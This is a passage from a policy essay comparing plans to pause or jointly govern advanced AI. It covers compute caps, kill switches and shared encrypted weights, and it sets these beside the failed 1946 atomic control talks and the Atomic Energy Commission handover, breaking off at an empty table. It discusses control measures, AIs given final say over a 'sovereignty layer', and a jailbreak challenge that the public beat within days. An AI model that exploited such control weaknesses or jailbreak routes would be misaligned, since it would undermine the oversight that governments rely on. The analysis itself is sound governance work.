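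The governments also gain money. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, reports that the Consortium limits how many robots each country may have. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If the US government sold every permit at that price, it would collect $16 trillion, about three times its 2025 revenue. Under the plan, such income would go to citizens, which Kokotajlo argues would spread economic power. The payments would also make most people dependent on the state, because only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

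In the last transfer in Plan A, around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", once people are very certain that the AIs share human aims. Elected or party leaders continue to run ordinary policy. If one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI that controlled the missiles would refuse. Kokotajlo stresses that governments would choose this step and could delay it for as long as the technical problems remained unsolved. Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 to make the further step to superintelligence if they needed that long.

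This would solve the problem of a leader who refuses to leave, provided that the leader cannot switch the AI off. But then a later government with good reasons to take back control could not do so either. The arrangement depends on someone judging the AIs trustworthy, and Alexander does not say who. Companies that sell the systems and governments tired of the pause would both have an interest in reaching that judgement early. According to the review, the authors seem careful not to call the decision wise.

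### The MIRI agreement: a halt with no date

Scher and colleagues would put AI under an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council could admit others, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. They would ban training any model that takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for anything above 10²². The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

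Under the agreement, companies could keep selling the AI they already have, which would preserve much of their revenue for a time, but they would lose the right to build anything better. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, which probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Officials would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect violations.

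The ban on research is there because the compute limits would not last without it. The authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *t* years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

After about 4.2 years, this falls below 10²², the level under which nobody needs approval. A council that allowed the research would have to keep lowering its limits, and would eventually have to inspect home computers. Either way, it would need to control more of ordinary life than the term "compute limit" suggests.

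The halt would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. The plan leaves the exact conditions open but suggests several. Researchers should have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should be able to prevent misuse, and a globally monitored project should exist to carry the work forward. The last condition implies that today's companies might never return to the frontier, even if the halt succeeded.

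Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that the halt would enable authoritarian rule by comparing it with the alternative. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards for the halt, they propose narrow powers, openness and joint control by several states. The comparison favours the halt in one important respect, because a council that forbids superintelligence does not have one to use against anybody.

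Two members may do little to check each other. The United States and China distrust each other enough to expose cheating, but they could share an interest in keeping every other country out. If ending the halt takes both their votes, either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it had fallen behind in AI and was content for the other to make no progress.

### Intelsat for AGI: a vote for every founder

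MacAskill's project would keep developing AI. Its members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without permission, and the project would hire one or more companies to carry out training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This might bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project without competitors could pause for a few months whenever the work became dangerous.

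The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% to other governments and to companies, but companies would get no vote.

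Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and what values it should have. They need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share counts towards the total, the United States and the other founders together hold 67%, which is just enough. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need other members' support to pass one.

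The result changes if only the shares that carry votes count. Suppose companies bought the whole 23%. Countries would then hold 77% of the shares, and the American part of the vote would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

That is slightly more than two-thirds, so the only remaining restraint on the United States would be the rule that six founders must agree. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the proposal but leaves it out of his draft treaty. He warns that many of his specifics are surely wrong, and this one would be easy to fix. Still, the example shows that a sale of shares that has nothing to do with voting can remove a check on the strongest member.

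MacAskill's plan backs up votes with physical and technical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. These measures would give the smaller members some effective control in addition to their formal rights, though it mostly lets them stop a model rather than direct it. Once the founders have unlocked the weights for daily use, everyone also depends on the people who guard the working copy.

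The treaty would set temporary rules, which the parties would have to replace with permanent ones within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill takes the idea from Intelsat, which also began with temporary rules. He wants to avoid locking in major decisions while people still understand so little.

A deadline five years after AGI may be too late, because MacAskill thinks superintelligence could follow AGI very soon. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the date. Amending the treaty is a major decision, which the United States can block, and in the meantime it can settle ordinary business alone. The United States would therefore have the least reason to hurry, and the deadline would put pressure on it only if it lost something when the date passed.

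### How would anyone know when to stop slowing down?

All three plans are vague about when the limits should loosen. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that the parties agree on in advance. When somebody fulfils it, the limits loosen or end. The signatories could raise Finke's compute cap in steps until it no longer restricted anyone.

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear arms, missile defence, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None contained criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most set a duration or explain how a single country can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which many members still do not recognise. The lack of ending criteria is less surprising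 in a treaty like the biological weapons ban, because its signatories do not want to lift it. Supporters of a limit on AI who do want to lift it later therefore have few precedents to follow.

A good relaxation condition, in Finke's analysis, should pass four tests:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks whether AI has really become safe to develop, even when companies or governments try to game it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether somebody has met it.
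- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a country that changes its mind has some way out, since otherwise it may refuse to sign or may cheat.
- **Precedent:** governments have used something like it before, with success.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. These are Finke's grades for seven candidates, where "high" is always good:

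| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
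| Leave the condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The conditions for ending a slowdown that are easy to check are also easy to exploit. If the restrictions were due to expire on a set date, companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If they ended after a period without accidents, somebody who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. An accident-free period under restrictions would also show little about what might happen without them. If the restrictions could end only after a particular country had joined a global project, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

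Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores best on accuracy, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. A council of experts could judge, but governments might disagree with it about whether mass unemployment matters as much as an AI that escapes control. Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days.

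Finke proposes a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation, set up at the start, would propose conditions for relaxing the limit that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The conditions would apply only if the signatories accepted them. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it. Any signatory could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started to build one.

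Under these rules, the organisation would find it hard to stay on longer than it is wanted, because it only makes proposals. But an extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the limit to expire. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the danger a good deal but might also be too short. Finke's default therefore favours those who want to resume development soon, unlike MacAskill's treaty, under which a missed deadline would favour whoever is already in charge.

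### Does the exit have to come first?

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues for stopping first and deciding these questions afterwards. There is a good case for that order, because negotiations over who develops superintelligence in ten years could take so long that somebody builds it before they end. People would also know more later. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed today, would give many contradictory answers about what makes AI safe. A few years of restrictions would show how quickly safety research advances without a race.

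Even *AI 2040 Plan A* expresses some sympathy for this view. It compares its plan with "Plan S", an almost complete stop. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it describes the best version of Plan S as one in which governments first stop making frontier AI more capable, then resume once the world has had several years to plan. It would favour Plan S if the deal were expected to be stable and more capable AI were expected to add little to safety research. It prefers Plan A because, it says, the stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

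A government asked to stop first would give up something valuable without knowing what it would get back, or when. Finke reports that some people see the lack of an agreed ending as an obstacle to any agreement. Whoever ran the stop would be well placed to shape what came next, since they would have the inspectors and the data and would be used to being in charge.

Another common worry is that a stop would never end, because no politician would want to restart a technology that the public had learned to fear. The scenario's description of Plan S gives this some support. In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI research becomes "as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning research is among biologists". A generation of researchers would move to other fields, leaving nobody to argue for a return. If existing AI stayed in use, as Scher and colleagues propose, voters would also have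 less reason to demand more.

Judging by the history of arms control, an early and disorderly restart of AI development looks more likely than a permanent stop. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which lapsed two years later. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, after Russia had suspended its participation. These limits ended because a party saw an advantage in escaping them, and the advantage in AI could be larger. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also lobby for a restart every year.

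Nuclear power is a closer parallel for public fear. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it kept most of the plants and created a new regulator that could approve restarts. The first reactor restarted under the new rules in 2015, and by the end of 2025 utilities had restarted 14 of the 33 operable reactors. Two countries are limited evidence, and reactors are easier to inspect than AI models. Still, Japan's experience suggests that a frightened public can accept a restart when there is a body that can approve it, and that the process may take much longer than the industry would like.

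Some supporters of a halt would reply that a slow restart is worth accepting, since a mistake with superintelligence could be permanent. Alexander, who also wants to slow down, warns against waiting too long, because other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue in the meantime, and better AI might help prevent them. He thinks these dangers are a reason to wait decades at most, though nobody can settle today how long the wait should be.

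Before they stop AI development, governments could decide who may propose a restart, whose consent it needs and what happens if the parties fail to agree by a certain date. They could settle these smaller questions without first agreeing on when AI is safe. If they don't decide what happens when the parties fail to agree, the outcome will depend on who controls the chips and the inspectors at the time.

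## Why is it hard to agree on a handover in advance?

Suppose a developer and a successor have agreed when the handover will happen and on what terms. The developer would give up its power that day, but much of what it gets in return, such as a share of the profits or a say in later decisions, would come afterwards, from a successor that was by then the stronger party. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

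The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states fight. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

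A declining state may attack a rising rival for a similar reason. In Fearon's account, it fears having to accept a worse peace later, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other's motives. A company could think well of every official at a new AI regulator and still refuse to hand over its models, because future officials would hold the same power. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

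Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that once the rising side is stronger, it will not settle for less than it could take by force, so it can credibly promise the other side at most the rest of what they are bargaining over. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting (the bargaining surplus).

### A two-period illustration

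The numbers here are made up to show the logic and do not estimate anything. Control of a technology is worth 1 in each of two periods. The present holder has two choices:

- It can try to keep control for good. This costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, it gets nothing in either period.
- It can keep control for period one and then hand over, in return for a share *q* of the value in period two.

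The holder multiplies anything it gets in period two by *d*, which is 1 if it cares about the future as much as the present and less if it is impatient. Trying to keep control is then worth *p*(1 + *d*) − *c*, and handing over is worth 1 + *dq*. The holder hands over only if

1 + *dq* ≥ *p*(1 + *d*) − *c*

With *p* = 0.9, *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so *q* must be at least 0.7.

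A successor should be willing to give the holder that share. If the holder tried to keep control, the successor would have a 10% chance of getting both periods, which is worth 0.2. After a handover it gets 1 − *q*, which is more than 0.2 as long as *q* is below 0.8. Both sides therefore gain from any share between 0.7 and 0.8. But once the successor has control in period two, it would do better by giving the holder nothing. A holder that foresees this expects 1 from a handover and 1.7 from trying to keep control, so it doesn't hand over.

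The same example shows Powell's limit on promises. Suppose the old holder could still win control back in period two with probability *r*, but would lose a further 0.1 by trying. The successor would then leave it *r* − 0.1, just enough that it would gain nothing from an attempt. For that to reach 0.7, *r* must be 0.8. The old holder would therefore agree only if it kept an 80% chance of taking everything back, which would mean handing over very little.

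The required share depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Smallest *q* the holder accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Control is worth 10 in period two | 0.88 |
| A failed attempt costs the holder only period two | 0.80 |
| The holder values the future half as much (*d* = 0.5) | 0.50 |
| Keeping control is more costly (*c* = 0.5) | 0.30 |
| Keeping control is less likely to work (*p* = 0.6) | 0.10 |

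The model assumes that control is worth the same in both periods, but people who expect superintelligence think it will be worth far more later, and this may be what matters most about AI. The model also uses a single value of *p*, although the two sides may disagree about it, because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. A holder that overrates its chances by 0.1 will demand 0.2 more. The term *c* covers only the holder's own losses, so a reckless attempt to keep control could look like a small loss to the holder and be ruinous for everyone else. A low *d* might describe a politician about to leave office, who would settle for less than the country should.

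The example also treats the holder as one person. Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer a large share of a small total to a small share of a large one, so a company's founders might refuse a deal that its shareholders would welcome. The example also has only two periods, so neither side has a reputation to protect. In a later paper, *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, Fearon modelled states that deal with each other indefinitely. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes each side hold out longer for good terms, because those terms will apply for longer.

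Finally, the holder in the example must either fight for permanent control or hand over, but a real holder can also wait, as the United States did after 1945.

### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a commission to work out how to control atomic energy. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority led work on an American plan. A small group of consultants wrote most of it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory.

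The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license safer work. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plants were to be spread across countries so that no state would be at a great disadvantage if the system collapsed. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could seize the plants on theirs.

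In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants treat knowledge and physical facilities differently during the transition. The bombs and factories would stay in the United States for years, so the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. Knowledge could not be taken back, and the consultants thought early disclosures might shorten a rival's bomb project by a year or so, or perhaps not at all. They considered this acceptable because they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

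They said that control of raw materials had to come first but left most of the order to negotiators. They thought the sequence might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. That separation seems too neat, because for two governments that distrusted each other, the order of the steps determined who would be exposed to a broken promise, and for how long.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives liked him. Baruch changed the plan. In his speech of June 14 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no great power should be able to protect them with its veto in the Security Council. He warned that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants. The United States would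 stop making bombs only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

The Baruch Plan called for an early survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn where the Soviet deposits were and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

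Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Papers Past's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY* reported that states would first outlaw atomic weapons, then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Gromyko later added that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there, so the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in exchange for a Soviet promise that the Council could not enforce without Moscow's consent.

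Each government was asking the other to go first. If the United States gave up its bombs and shared its knowledge, the Soviet Union could use that knowledge to build its own bombs. If the Soviet Union opened its territory, the United States would know what to bomb. Like the holder in the example above, each would have been giving up something it could not recover.

Stalin made a small concession in November 1946. In cables described by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved permanent international inspection of atomic energy under the Security Council. Holloway doesn't conclude that Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. On December 30 the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American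 proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

Many American officials thought they had time to wait. General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, about three and a half years after the Acheson-Lilienthal report and earlier than the range the consultants had estimated. In the example's terms, the United States overestimated *p* and so asked for too much.

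Some people argued for keeping the American nuclear monopoly by force. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten one. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, knew little about where the Soviet atomic sites were, and expected the Red Army to overrun much of Europe if it attacked. It neither attacked nor handed over control, and an arms race followed.

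### Could any version have worked?

Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

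Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, including conflicting interests, growing mistrust and weak support in both countries. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement. They emphasise the problem of inspection, since any system open enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet weaknesses to a country that already had bombs and bombers. They also quote Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

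That is a recollection from long afterwards, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have studied the Soviet side far less than the American. The Soviet Union also never had to respond to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as it stood before Baruch's changes. Still, that plan would have required Stalin to stop his programme and admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, possibly for years. A gentler offer might have made the talks friendlier, but it's hard to see how it would have removed that imbalance.

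### Ways to make a promise believable

An agreement can make a handover more attractive by making *q* more certain, lowering *p*, or raising *c*. Negotiators have several ways to do this, all with drawbacks.

**Small steps.** If power passes gradually, the holder can stop as soon as the successor breaks its word, so it never has to rely on a large promise. Powell, building on a model of Fearon's, shows that two states bargaining over territory need not fight if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly. They may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the odds suddenly. The more fighting would destroy, the larger the jump they can withstand. If it would destroy a fraction *f* of what is at stake, Powell finds that a jump of about *f*/(1 − *f*) makes war certain between patient states. If *f* is one fifth, that jump is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points.

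Some parts of a technology can't be handed over in small steps. A developer can let inspectors into one data centre at a time, but once it has given someone a full copy of its model weights, it can't regain sole possession of them. Gradual transfer may also only slow the loss of power. In Fearon's model, when small gains greatly improve the odds, the weaker side avoids war but is still "nearly or completely eliminated over time". An AI company that accepted evaluators, then a veto, then a speed limit might find each step tolerable and end up with little left to bargain with. A limited scheme may still be more achievable than a complete one. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws that lesson from the 1946 plan, citing the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency that governments created in 1957.

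**Shared keys.** If each member held a key to a kill switch, as in MacAskill's plan, the old holder could threaten to switch the technology off if the successor withheld its share. Sharing keys before the handover also lowers *p*, because the holder can no longer carry on alone. However, if the successor cut the old holder's share from 0.7 to 0.3, switching the technology off would leave the old holder with nothing, so the successor might not believe the threat. Any member could also use its key to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

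The control each state holds over a handover also has to be physical, not just legal. Baruch spent much of 1946 arguing about the Security Council veto, which gave its holders legal control over punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided. The original report's plan to balance nuclear plants across countries would have protected states better than a vote.

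**Outside guarantors.** A strong third party could act as Fearon's sheriff and punish a successor that broke its promises or a holder that refused to hand over control. That makes *q* more certain and raises *c*. But a guarantor strong enough to coerce the successor could also take control itself, and a weaker one may decide that keeping its word is not worth it. In 1946, no neutral power was strong enough. The physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from several states, including Russia, which later invaded it.

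**Compensation.** Payment in advance removes the need for a promise about the future. In the example, a successor could pay 0.7 before the handover, keep the whole of period two, and be left with 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it expected from a struggle. This works best when a rich government buys out a company. A poorer successor may not be able to raise the money until it has control, and states seldom accept cash for their security. Classical European diplomacy often used territory instead. According to Fearon, a state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. Advance payment also shifts the commitment problem to the developer, which could take the money and secretly keep a copy of the weights.

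The old holder can keep a seat on the body that takes over, with votes or a right to appoint directors. This gives it early warning and a lawful way to defend its share, but a majority may be able to change the rules that give the seat its power. The Soviet Union had a seat on the atomic commission, but the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining from the December vote. Moscow had insisted on a veto from the start because of that dominance. But if the old holder can veto everything important, it has given up very little control, and the successor may have little reason to accept the deal.

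## What happened when the American atomic bomb project passed from the army to civilians?

While the talks on international control were failing, the United States transferred its own bomb program from the Manhattan Project, which the army ran, to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. The commission took over on January 1, 1947, sixteen and a half months after Japan's surrender. For most of that time, nobody knew who would control the program or whether its main laboratory would survive. Work slowed sharply, although nobody had decided to slow it.

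### An army waiting for its successor

General Groves expected a quick handover. The Department of Energy's *Postscript* describes his first policy as "hold the line", which meant keeping the plants and staff in working order, finishing construction already under way and saving money. In September 1945 he closed one uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and put part of another on standby.

By early 1946 Congress had still not passed a law, and the contracts with the companies that ran the sites were about to expire. Groves began to plan further ahead, even though this might limit a future commission's choices. He extended most of the contracts to mid-1947. DuPont, the chemical company that ran the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, insisted on leaving, so he replaced it with General Electric. In return, General Electric got a new government-owned laboratory for nuclear power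 work near its plant in Schenectady, New York. That promise later caused trouble for the commission. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) report in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, that by April 1947 the company wanted to spend $36 million on the laboratory. The commission held spending to the original $20 million because it needed the company's engineers to work on Hanford.

Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, lost the most staff. Its staff had reached 3,000 during the war and had fallen close to a low of 1,000 by October 1945, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), written in 1946 and 1947, reports that technical work almost stopped. All eight leaders of the wartime technical divisions had left by February 8, 1946, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The laboratory also had to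 replace about 1,600 enlisted men as the army discharged them.

Many of these people would have left no matter who owned the project. Universities were starting a new academic year and offering higher salaries, and the soldiers wanted to go home. Living conditions were also poor, and in February 1946 the town's water pipes froze for weeks. But uncertainty about the future made it even harder to keep people. Some staff thought the laboratory should close and become a monument. Norris Bradbury, the physicist who succeeded Oppenheimer as director in October 1945, agreed to serve for only six months or until Congress passed a law, whichever came first.

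In May 1946 Bradbury announced that the laboratory would stop paying for departing employees' travel home on September 1. Undecided employees then chose whether to stay, and the size of the staff stabilized. Truslow and Smith credit the deadline, but on August 1 President Truman signed the law that settled the project's future, so some people may have stayed because of the law instead.

After the departures, the army concluded that Los Alamos had lost, at least temporarily, the ability to keep implosion bombs ready for war. These bombs, the type dropped on Nagasaki, used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The army concentrated production on the simpler Hiroshima type, which fired one piece of uranium into another and used the material very wastefully. In the summer of 1946 the laboratory also supplied the bombs for two test explosions at Bikini in the Pacific, which occupied about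 an eighth of its staff. On September 24, his last day at Los Alamos, the senior physicist John Manley wrote to Groves. According to Y-12's *Production work up for grabs*, he warned that the laboratory could no longer maintain the nuclear position that the United States had advertised to the world.

### The law that settled who would own it

The law took so long because Congress disagreed about how much control the military should keep. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had largely drafted. It provided for a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it also set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking the security rules. Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists in Chicago and at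 Oak Ridge objected that it would continue military control of research in peacetime.

They organised opposition in Washington, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the bill. Truman then withdrew his support. On December 20 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which Groves considered too weak on security. The Senate wanted an all-civilian commission, while the House wanted one seat for the military. Time reported that the House backed down. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five civilians, and Vandenberg won an amendment that gave the military a formal liaison committee.

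The scientists won less on secrecy. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons and nuclear materials. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty, a harsher punishment than the one scientists had opposed in the May-Johnson bill.

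### What the commission inherited

On January 1, 1947, the commission took formal control of sites in thirteen states. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the workforce included more than 2,000 military personnel, 4,000 civilian officials and 38,000 contractor employees, so about 86% of workers kept the same employer. Carroll Wilson, the commission's 36-year-old general manager, had a Washington staff of about a dozen, so army officers continued to run the field offices, and the commission took months to gain effective control. Hewlett and Duncan believe that the programme would have collapsed without those officers.

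In March 1947 a dispute at Oak Ridge showed how unclear the lines of authority were. The physicist Eugene Wigner's team was experimenting with enough uranium to start a chain reaction. In 1946, after an accident at Los Alamos killed a scientist, Groves had ordered laboratories to get approval for such experiments. Wigner thought the order no longer applied under the commission and that he answered to Monsanto, the contractor that ran the laboratory. Walter Williams, the commission's director of production, disagreed and stopped the work. It took Wigner two weeks to get approval.

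The Hanford reactors were in poor condition. Long use had made their graphite cores swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium fuel. Engineers feared that all three reactors might become unusable within a few years. In March 1946 the army had put the oldest one on standby to preserve it and had reduced the power of the other two. By 1947 they were producing plutonium at a fraction of the wartime rate.

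Existing bombs depended on the reactors too. Implosion bombs used polonium to start the chain reaction, and polonium has a half-life of 138 days. The share of it that remains after a year is

(½)^(365/138) ≈ 0.16

Without replacement, about 84% of a bomb's polonium would therefore be gone in a year. The *Postscript* says that if production stopped, the existing weapons could have become useless within months.

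Hanford also wasted scarce uranium. Its chemical plants extracted the plutonium from used fuel and sent the uranium into waste tanks, although the commission depended mainly on a single mine in the Belgian Congo for new ore. Chemists had proposed a process to recover both metals, but the army had been reluctant to pay for clearly peacetime research, so Hanford still lacked a better process when the commission took over.

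### How the president learned the size of the arsenal

Under the army, only Groves and a few of his staff had known how many bombs there were. In January 1947 Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the five commissioners, inspected the stockpile at Los Alamos. On February 2 he described it to the commission's scientific advisers, who closed their notebooks before he began. Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, had allowed Bacher to give the numbers only aloud and to within 20%.

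The commissioners took the news to the White House on April 3. In their report to Truman, they wrote that "the present supply of atomic bombs is very small" and left a blank for the number, which Lilienthal supplied aloud. None of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that had assembled bombs no longer existed, and the army had not finished training replacements. Truman was visibly shocked, which suggests that nobody had told him so plainly before. He later locked the report in his personal safe.

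Hewlett and Duncan had to leave out the number of bombs because it was still classified in 1972. A later Department of Energy fact sheet lists 9 at the end of 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 11 and 32 for the same years. The official figures are probably better, and both counts are far lower than the public would have guessed. A year before the briefing, Lilienthal's own report on international control, in the version on Atomic Archive, had listed a "strategic stockpile" among the country's advantages.

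The official history may make the project the commission inherited look worse than it was. Hewlett and Duncan worked for the commission and told the story from the commissioners' point of view, and new managers benefit when their predecessors look bad. But the army itself had shut down the Hanford reactor, and Manley had written his warning before Truman named the commissioners, so the project was already in poor condition under Groves. It is harder to say how much of this to blame on the wait for a successor. The graphite would have swollen anyway, but a permanent owner could have paid for a better chemical process and given people at Los Alamos a reason to stay.

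The commission then faced its own period of uncertainty because the Senate had not yet confirmed its members. Hearings began on January 27. Senator Kenneth McKellar, who had fought with Lilienthal over jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, spent weeks trying to prove that Lilienthal was a communist sympathiser. Lilienthal was exhausted and "near panic" by early February, according to Hewlett and Duncan, who draw here on his journals. On April 3, while the commissioners were meeting with Truman, the Senate voted 52 to 38 against sending the nominations back to committee. It confirmed the commissioners six days later. For more than three months, the leaders of the country's most sensitive programme could have lost their jobs at any moment, and they avoided speaking out on policy.

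The program then recovered fairly quickly. The commission gave priority to Los Alamos, ordered new reactors for Hanford and tested improved bombs in the Pacific in the spring of 1948. By the Department of Energy's count, the stockpile reached 50 bombs at the end of 1948 and 170 at the end of 1949.

### Who could check the commission?

Groves had answered to very few people. The Act made the commission answer to several bodies:

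| Body | What it could do | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
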